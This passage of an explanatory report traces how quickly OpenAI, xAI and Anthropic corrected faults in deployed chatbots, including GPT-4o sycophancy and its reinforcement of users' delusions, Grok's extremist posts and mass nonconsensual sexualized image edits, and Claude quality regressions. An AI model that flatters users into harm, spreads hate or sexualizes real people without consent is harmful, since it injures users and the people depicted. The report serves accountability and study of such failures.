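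Pulipaka and colleagues show why the remaining sycophancy is harder to notice than the April kind. In their test, a simulated user sends a model five messages and keeps pressing for agreement, for example by insisting or by describing their distress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave in in 27.4 percent of the sycophancy scenarios, close to the best of eight models, while the worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave in in 64.4 percent. The researchers favored scenarios that another model had already failed, so these are not rates for everyday use. But 94 percent of the failures came after the first reply, so a screenshot of a single answer, which was enough to expose the April update, would miss nearly all of them.

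Their results also complicate OpenAI's view that prompts have limited effect. An added instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27.4 to 3.1 percent, but it also made the model colder. In the scenarios that tested for coldness, the model's failures to acknowledge feelings users had expressed rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy to 8.2 percent without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt by hand to their own scoring rules. A developer can therefore reduce flattery overnight by changing the prompt, but a quick instruction can introduce another fault that users dislike just as much.

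### Reliance on GPT-4o and its retirement

Some of the most serious reports concern conversations that began before the update was released on April 24, so withdrawing it could not have prevented them. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The same month, Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to the chatbot about suicide. He died in April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August.

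Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by early 2026 and said that most involved GPT-4o. Neither count measures how much the model contributed. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have had a crisis anyway, and GPT-4o was the default until August 2025, so one would expect it to appear in most cases. The conversations are better evidence against the model, because it agreed with delusions that a safer chatbot would have questioned. By February 2026, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, breakdowns and at least one killing.

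OpenAI added safeguards over the following months. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The company began suggesting breaks during long sessions, searching conversations for signs of self-harm, and offering alerts to parents. On October 3, 2025, it updated the default model again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65 to 80 percent reduction in unsatisfactory responses to people in distress.

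Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that compared it with GPT-4o, said GPT-5 detected mental health problems better but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o itself when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but quickly restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests from users. Many of these users valued the warmth that worried doctors. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creativity people had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

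People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer alternatives, a reason the announcement does not mention. The 0.1 percent usage figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because by then only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, that share could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Some users responded by building their own versions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

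How long OpenAI took to correct GPT-4o therefore depends on whether the fault is the April update or the underlying tendency to flatter. The restored version's date in the table is March 27, the day of the GPT-4o update that eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* describes.

| Fault | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| April update | April 24, 2025: rollout begins | April 27, 2025: new system prompt | 3 |
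| April update | April 24, 2025: rollout begins | April 29, 2025: rollback complete | 5 |
| Tendency to flatter | March 27, 2025: restored version first released | August 7, 2025: GPT-5 published | 133 |
| Tendency to flatter | February 12, 2025: staff call it a priority | August 7, 2025: GPT-5 published | 176 |
| Tendency to flatter | March 27, 2025: restored version first released | February 13, 2026: GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | 323 |

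August 7 is the fairest end date for most people, because the default model changed then and most users never choose another. Subscribers who went back to GPT-4o were exposed until February 2026. GPT-5 reduced the flattery but did not eliminate it, so neither date marks a complete correction. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) confirms that GPT-4o stayed available to other companies through the API, so the model could still be answering people in products that OpenAI does not run.

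## Why was Grok corrected within hours in some cases and weeks in another?

In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, silenced its chatbot Grok within a day of its extremist posts. xAI took two to three weeks to restrict the sexualized image edits that spread around the following New Year, although both came from the same public account. xAI also owned X, formerly Twitter, which in March 2025 began letting users tag Grok under other people's posts and get a public reply. Grok's own app and website show output only to the person who asked for it.

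### Instructions that xAI reversed

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found that its prompt included an instruction to ignore sources naming Musk or Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said xAI had reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out, according to PolitiFact's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). The reversal may not have restored the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions tests in April in which Grok still avoided its earlier criticism of the two men, even though xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The company may have been steering the model in another way, such as further training.

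On May 14, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball pitcher's salary or a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the replies, that same day. They stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on May 15, it wrote that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 AM on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

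xAI gave a clock time for the change that started this incident but apparently none for its reversal, so the replies lasted somewhere between a few hours and the 21 hours that remained of May 14. The start time is also uncertain by an hour, because xAI wrote "PST" when California was on daylight time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp equivalent to 9:50 PM on May 15 in California, so xAI explained the fault less than 43 hours after it began.

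A related fault may have continued after the repair. On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt caused this too, since it reportedly included an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives. The evidence for that wording is poor because it came from Grok, and chatbots often invent such details. xAI did not clarify whether the two faults were connected. By May 21, Grok was answering questions on both topics from mainstream academic sources. If the faults had one cause, the incident lasted up to a week.

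xAI promised three safeguards after the May incident. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, make it impossible for employees to change a prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team working around the clock.

Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler." Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) summarizes xAI's account. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the chatbot reactivated old instructions that xAI no longer intended to use. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the account's replies, which puts the pause at about 3 PM Pacific.

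Independent evidence supports that time. Czopek reports that around 6 PM Eastern (3 PM Pacific), Grok's account called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error." About an hour later, the account said that work was under way to remove the posts and that xAI had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it.

These posts are hard to treat as acknowledgments by xAI, because the model writes most of what appears on the account and a chatbot will apologize for nearly anything if users press it. The second post does read as though staff wrote it, which would date xAI's acknowledgment to the evening of July 8. The first statement that certainly came from the developer was on July 9, when Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and that xAI was addressing this. His explanation was incomplete at best, since some of the Nazi references had come without any prompting.

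xAI published its apology late on Friday, July 11, in the United States, which was already July 12 in Europe. By then, it had removed the deprecated code and restructured the system around it. Correction therefore took about four days from the update, and containment 16 hours.

### Two start dates for the July posts

Czopek dates the start of the July incident earlier, to the weekend of July 4. That weekend, xAI changed the published prompt, telling Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." Musk announced on July 4 that Grok had improved significantly, and the extremist posts followed.

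Nobody has published the hour of the weekend change. Grok ran with the new instructions for 39 to 111 hours before the pause, depending on whether the change came at the end of July 6 or the start of July 4. On this account, xAI took two to seven times as long to contain the fault as it said.

The timing of the posts supports xAI's explanation. The extremist posts that Czopek describes date from July 8, at least a full day after the new prompt took effect. xAI also reported running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones cause an effect, and traced the behavior to three lines in the old instructions. These told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct," to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contains hate speech, an instruction to match the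 tone produces more of it, much as long hostile conversations had made Bing Chat hostile.

However, only xAI could run those experiments, and it was more comfortable for the company to blame forgotten code than a change its owner had just advertised. Czopek's article appeared on July 10, a day before xAI's explanation, so it could not compare the two explanations. It relies on the order of events and on an expert's view that a single sentence in a prompt can transform a chatbot's answers.

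The faulty behavior may have required both changes. The weekend's instruction was probably still in force on July 8, and the old lines pushed Grok in the same direction. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4o, where several changes that each looked harmless produced flattery together. If the same thing happened with Grok, the faulty behavior began when the second change took effect, so 11 PM on July 7 is the right start time even though xAI's explanation leaves out part of the cause.

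The July incident has a second possible start date only because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident. Reporters could read the weekend's prompt change on GitHub, and The Verge covered it on July 7, before the worst posts. Outsiders apparently could not see the code that brought back the older instructions.

### The undressing requests of May 2025

People were already using Grok to undress women in photographs eight months before the practice became a scandal. The earliest dated report, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025), appeared on the technology site 404 Media on May 6, after Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, alerted the site. When a user replied to a woman's photo with "remove her clothes," Grok would post a version showing her in a bikini or lingerie, though it would not produce full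 nudity. Dozens of users appeared to be making such requests, and the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* (Newcombe).

X seems to have blocked the requests within about a day or two of the first report, and at most about two months after it began letting users tag Grok in replies. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* found that Grok answered similar requests on images posted after May 7 with "I can't help with that."

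Grok later began accepting the blocked requests again. In January 2026, Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* (2026) noted that X's chatbot was being criticized for the same requests a second time. The sources do not establish when Grok started accepting them again. X may have removed the block, users may have found wording that it did not cover, or a new editing feature may have bypassed it.

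### How large the surge was

That feature was a button labeled "Edit image," which let any user alter any public picture on X by typing a request. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on December 25, 2025, that the button was already available and that people could not opt out and were not notified when someone edited their picture. The first objections came largely from artists. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduces a December 25 post by a user who would no longer post pictures, including cartoons, on X.

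Sources give different accounts of how the trouble started. Newswav says that X offered the feature to users on December 29. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, relays reports that blame "spicy mode," a setting of Grok's image and video generators. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge in interest to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from December 31 to January 8.

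Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualized. The earliest data come from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research organization AI Forensics. On January 2, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that had tagged Grok between December 25 and January 1. At least a quarter of them asked for an image. Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted for 8,500 users in the same period, without filtering by content. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model to label each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether the person wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini.

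By this method, 53 percent of the images contained people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions, though a sample of 100 can be off by about 10 percentage points. Gemini classified 2 percent of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire. Some of the generated images showed children under five.

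The 53 percent would include anyone who asked for a beach picture of themselves, so it is not a count of abuse. Still, 97.5 percent of the replies that tagged Grok for any purpose came from someone other than the original poster. The report's examples include teenagers who asked for a harmless edit of their own photo. Men then asked Grok to put the teenagers in a tiny bikini or a sexual pose, and it complied.

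Conger and colleagues, writing in the New York Times, used two AI models to analyze 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, and staff reviewed a selection by hand. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million posts, about 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, classified 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children.

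The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about 18,500 to 27,500. The center's definition also covered swimwear and underwear, so *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) goes beyond this evidence in calling at least 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, which is a legal category. On any of these estimates, the abuse was on a far larger scale than in May, when it involved dozens of users.

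### From blaming users to restricting the feature

X's first official response was to hold users responsible. On Friday, January 2, the French government called the images "clearly illegal," according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). The next day, X's safety team wrote that it would remove illegal content and suspend accounts, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the team did not apologize or announce any change to Grok. The only illegal content the team named was child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, objected that many countries also outlaw fake intimate images of adults.

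*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on January 3 that Grok's account was posting that it had identified "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them. In May 2025 the account had similarly told a critic that there was "a gap in our safeguards." Counting either post as an acknowledgment by xAI would attribute to the company an admission that its safety team did not make in its own statement.

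Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users. Around this time, Grok was generating about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to a researcher's 24-hour count reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). On January 6, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images. On January 7 and 8, Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's growth and features, by Indicator's count.

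X then limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The New York Times dates this to January 8 and Indicator to January 9, probably because of time zones. The limit greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still get the same behavior.

X answered Ofcom by the deadline, but the regulator opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). On January 14, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, and that it produces pictures only when users ask and refuses anything illegal. Most of the complaints, however, concerned bikinis, underwear and sexual poses rather than nudity.

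Later on January 14, US time, X announced that Grok's account would no longer let any user, paying or not, edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images where they are illegal. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that California's attorney general was also investigating by then.

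The restriction had gaps from the start. On the morning of January 15, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear, according to Taylor Wessing. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's app and website had no such limits.

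### What later tests found

On X itself, the restrictions largely worked. A follow-up, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. A paywall reduces the number of images but does not necessarily change what they show, so X may have begun filtering requests before it announced the wider restriction.

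AI Forensics reported that Grok's app and website could produce far more explicit pictures than its account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another to the chatbot and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often telling it that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28. With so few prompts, the drop from 82 to 67 percent could easily be chance. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases where it did not comply. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every similar request.

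There is less evidence about the rest of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes Grok videos, including one of Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and sued xAI in January, but hosting an old video is different from making a new one. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Grok was still generating sexualized images without consent, but it cited Reuters and seems to repeat the results of the January test. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* reports that X has since added typed photo editing with Grok to its photo editor, so the company did not give up on the function.

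Official investigations have produced no verdict. On October 14, 2026, 275 days after opening its case, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that accounts without verified ages could sometimes reach pornography on X, and the company fixed this at once. Ofcom made no finding on the child-protection duties it set aside. It has done its own testing but has not yet issued provisional findings on the illegal-content duties. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists an audit of Grok on X that Ofcom scheduled for February and March.

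In a February 3 update on its case, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok, because British online safety law mostly excludes images that a chatbot makes for one user in private. Reuters had just found the behavior continuing in the standalone Grok. Also on February 3, Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate case covering both X and xAI.

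The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 and had not decided it by December 3, 311 days later. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item." An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nude images took effect the same week Vergnolle's article appeared.

### A disowned output and a working feature

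The intervals below run to containment, because the image edits have no established date of durable correction.

| Fault | Start | Containment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" replies | May 14, 2025, 3:15 AM Pacific | May 14: replies stop | Under 21 hours |
| Extremist posts, xAI's onset | July 7, 2025, 11 PM Pacific | July 8, 3 PM: replies paused | 16 hours |
| Extremist posts, earlier onset | July 4 to 6, 2025 | July 8, 3 PM: replies paused | 39 to 111 hours |
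| Undressing requests | May 6, 2025: first report | About May 7 or 8: Grok refuses | 1 or 2 days |
| Image edits | December 25, 2025: button available | January 8, 2026: paying users only | 14 days |
| Image edits | December 25, 2025: button available | January 14, 2026: wider restriction | 20 days |

The last interval, for the image edits, shortens to 16 days if the feature arrived on December 29, or to 14 days if Musk's post set off the surge. With either start date, this correction still took weeks, compared with hours in the other cases.

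The difficulty of the technical work does not explain the difference. X could have switched the feature off, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people one day after acknowledging the problem. X had also blocked very similar requests in May 2025, soon after a single news report. Filtering millions of varied requests without refusing innocent ones is harder, but a company can suspend a feature while it works on the filter.

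A shortage of safety staff is a better but still partial explanation. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. A team that small could easily fail to test a new editing button. But xAI was presumably about as short of safety staff in July, when it paused Grok's replies within 16 hours.

The clearest difference is how xAI described the fault. Each time Grok's text went wrong, xAI could point to an unintended event, whether an employee's misjudgment, an unauthorized edit or a revived piece of old code. It could undo that event without losing anything it wanted to keep. The image edits came from a newly launched feature that was working as X had built it. Traffic was at a record, so restricting the feature meant giving up part of its success.

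Blaming users does not always delay a correction. Musk also blamed them in July, when he described Grok as too easy to manipulate, but xAI had already paused Grok's replies. In January, the argument came before any restriction and was used instead of one. If the people who typed illegal requests were at fault, the remedy was to suspend their accounts, and Grok needed no repair.

Outside pressure probably changed that position. X limited the feature to subscribers at about the time Ofcom's deadline expired and restricted it further two days after the formal investigation began. Publicity was also growing daily, so the timing does not prove that regulators caused either step. The terms of the second restriction are stronger evidence of their influence. X promised to block some images only in places where they are illegal, and Musk described Grok's operating principle as obeying the laws of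 each country. The company had accepted a legal limit on the feature without conceding that the behavior was wrong where the law allowed it.

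## Why did some faults last for weeks or months?

A single post was enough to expose each of Grok's faults, but other faults lasted for weeks or months because they became visible only when someone compared thousands of answers. A language model picks its words partly at random, and even a sound model sometimes answers badly. A user who gets one poor answer can't tell whether it came from a fault or from chance, and often the developer can't either.

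### "Lazy" answers from GPT-4

In late November 2023, users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had begun to avoid work. Digital Trends (2023) reproduces a November 28 post by someone who had asked for a table and received only its first three lines. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on December 7, California time, in a post from its ChatGPT account (ChatGPTapp, 2023). The company wrote that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the behavior was not intentional.

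Some readers took this to mean that the model had changed by itself. In a follow-up quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2023), OpenAI denied this and said that a fault may affect only some prompts, so customers and employees can take a long time to notice it. If the model had not changed since November 11, the complaints of late November were about either behavior more than two weeks old or a pattern that users saw in ordinary variation. Ars Technica (2024) favors the first explanation and traces the problem to GPT-4 Turbo, a new version that OpenAI released that month.

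On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo that, according to CIO Dive, was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness.'" By February 5, Altman was saying that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). The correction came 58 days after the November 28 post if dated from the new model's release, or up to 69 days after if dated from Altman's statement. The end date is less certain than the start because both statements describe what OpenAI expected of the new version. Neither statement gives a cause.

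### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

Anthropic did find the causes of a similar decline in 2025. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and also sells access through two cloud services, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each type of chip needs its own version of the serving code, and all versions should produce equally good answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that Anthropic introduced into this system in August 2025.

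| Bug | What went wrong | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer conversations | Sonnet 4: August 5 to September 4 |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on Google chips made wildly unsuitable words likely, such as Thai in an English answer | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4: August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4: August 25 to September 2 |
| Word selection | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5: rolled back September 4; Opus 3: rolled back September 12; possibly Sonnet 4 |

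The routing bug at first affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing (how traffic is spread across servers) and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

The fault affected a much larger share of users than of requests, because each user sends many requests. About 30 percent of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky," meaning the system tended to send the rest of a conversation to the server that had handled its first messages. Some users therefore got a series of weak answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports online contradicted each other.

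Ordinary testing had little chance of detecting the bug at its original size. Suppose Claude normally solves 70 percent of test tasks but only 50 percent when a request reaches the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.4 points, nine times as much. Even if 16 percent of requests went to the wrong server, the score would fall by 3.2 points, only about twice the typical chance variation.

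Even a larger test could have missed this routing error if Anthropic had mostly run its earlier tests outside the systems that serve real users. After the incident, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on those systems, specifically to catch such errors.

The post-mortem gives several other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a corrupted step may not affect a test score. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine when users had not reported them as feedback. The three bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Anthropic considered its reliance on noisy tests the more basic problem. Staff knew that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them with recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing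 change.

The word-selection bug was hard to find even for engineers who knew where to look. To choose each word, Claude's software ranks possible next words by probability, and on Google's chips it used a shortcut to find the most likely ones quickly. For certain combinations of workload and model, a bug in the shortcut returned completely wrong results. A patch that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide the bug. On August 26, engineers removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the related problem.

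After that, the bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly slower.

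Some engineers thought Anthropic was responding to the bugs in the wrong way. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noticed that Anthropic seemed to lack unit tests, which check a piece of code against a known right answer. He objected that Anthropic was planning even more evaluations of the model's overall quality. A unit test of the shortcut would have avoided noisy scores, but it would have caught this bug only if someone had thought to run it with the affected workloads. Anthropic did add one specific check, for unexpected characters in Claude's output.

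### When Anthropic acknowledged the bugs

Anthropic first acknowledged the problem at 17:02 UTC on August 29, in a notice mainly about Opus 4.1. According to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Opus 4.1 gave weaker answers from August 25 to 28, and Anthropic had rolled back the change responsible. Anthropic added that Opus 4 had the same problem and that a rollback was under way. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) put the duration at 56.5 hours and found the notice remarkable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. The reputation of such complaints may slow corrections, since it gives developers and other users a reason to dismiss accurate reports.

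The dates in the notice match those of the corrupted output, which continued in Sonnet 4 until September 2. If this was the same bug, Anthropic removed it from Sonnet 4 five days after removing it from another model.

The routing bug took longer to appear on the public status page. On September 9, 35 days after the bug began and 5 days after the fix, Anthropic reported there that it had affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4. Anthropic also reported a second bug, which had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. The entry mentioned an incident opened the week before, but it was the first of these notices to give the routing bug's dates.

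Anthropic added on September 12 that the second bug had also affected Opus 3, and it published the post-mortem on September 17.

The routing bug lasted 30 days if it ended when Anthropic deployed the fix on September 4, or 42 days if it ended when the fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI, by September 16. Anthropic had already described the problem as resolved in the September 9 entry. Bedrock had the fix by September 18, one day after the post-mortem, so Anthropic either forecast that date or added it later. These later dates matter little to most users, because the bug affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

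Users noticed the drop in Claude's quality before Anthropic's tests detected it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes developers sharing examples of broken code on Reddit, X and YouTube by late August. Some suspected Anthropic of weakening Claude to save computing power. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load.

### Claude Code in 2026

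Anthropic promised more sensitive tests after the 2025 bugs. Six months later, its tests and its staff's use of the product again failed to reproduce the problems users reported, this time with Claude Code. The three faults, which began on March 4, March 26 and April 16, were in the software and settings around the model.

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared to freeze, and Anthropic found in testing that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. A dialog box told users about the change. When users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default.

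The best-documented complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) dates it to April 2. She analyzed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first toward editing files immediately, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* publicized the complaint more widely.

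Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, on April 6, according to *Issue*, a time-stamped copy of the thread. He defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users, and said Anthropic would test a higher default for business customers. The next day, Anthropic restored high effort for everyone.

Another user in the thread reported that Claude was rushing to finish tasks even at high effort. Cherny reasonably asked for a bug report to determine whether there was a problem or the behavior was "within variance." By then, the bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning had been live for 11 days, and it did not depend on the effort setting. Anthropic fixed it four days later.

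Laurenzo blamed updates made in February, before any of the three faults that Anthropic later identified. Cherny gave two explanations. The first was that the interface now hid Claude's reasoning, so saved sessions would contain less of it even if Claude was thinking as much as before. The second was that since February 9 the model had decided for itself how long to think. Anthropic did not list this second change as a fault, but if it made Claude's answers worse, the decline began 23 days earlier than the company's account implies.

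### How one bug caused two kinds of complaint

The reasoning bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model with every message, and Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, or cache, to avoid reprocessing it each time. If a user leaves a session idle for more than an hour, the cache expires and the next message is slow and expensive. On March 26, Anthropic began deleting Claude's older reasoning in these sessions to reduce the text to reprocess.

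Claude Code should have deleted the older reasoning once, but it deleted all but the latest block with every message for the rest of the session. Claude could no longer see why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the stored copy and the servers had to reprocess the text. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. Users who complained about forgetfulness and users who complained about limits had no obvious reason to suspect the same bug.

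The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when the post-mortem appeared and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

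Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its own models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

### Why the faults looked like ordinary variation

Each fault affected different people at different times.

| Period in 2026 | Active fault | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 26 | Lower reasoning effort | Users who kept the default setting |
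| March 26 to April 7 | Lower effort and lost reasoning | Also anyone who returned to an idle session |
| April 7 to 10 | Lost reasoning | Anyone who returned to an idle session |
| April 10 to 16 | None | Nobody |
| April 16 to 20 | Length limit in the system prompt | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Two faults were active in early April, and they did not affect every user. A programmer who had chosen high effort and worked without long breaks would have noticed neither. A colleague with the same settings who returned from lunch would have found Claude forgetful until they started a new session. No single explanation would have fit all the reports. Restoring the old effort level on April 7 could not end the complaints because the reasoning bug was still active. Complaints also vary when nothing is wrong, so a new fault can be recognized only when it raises them above their usual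 level.

The length limit was the hardest of the three faults to detect in testing. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16 and found the model wordy, so it added an instruction to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless a task needed more. Anthropic had seen no loss of quality in several weeks of internal tests. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one of those tests, the limit lowered results by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. The fault lasted only four days, probably because engineers were already looking for the cause of the earlier ones.

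Even this end date is not entirely settled. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. This is only one report, and the user may have seen different instructions from the ones Anthropic removed.

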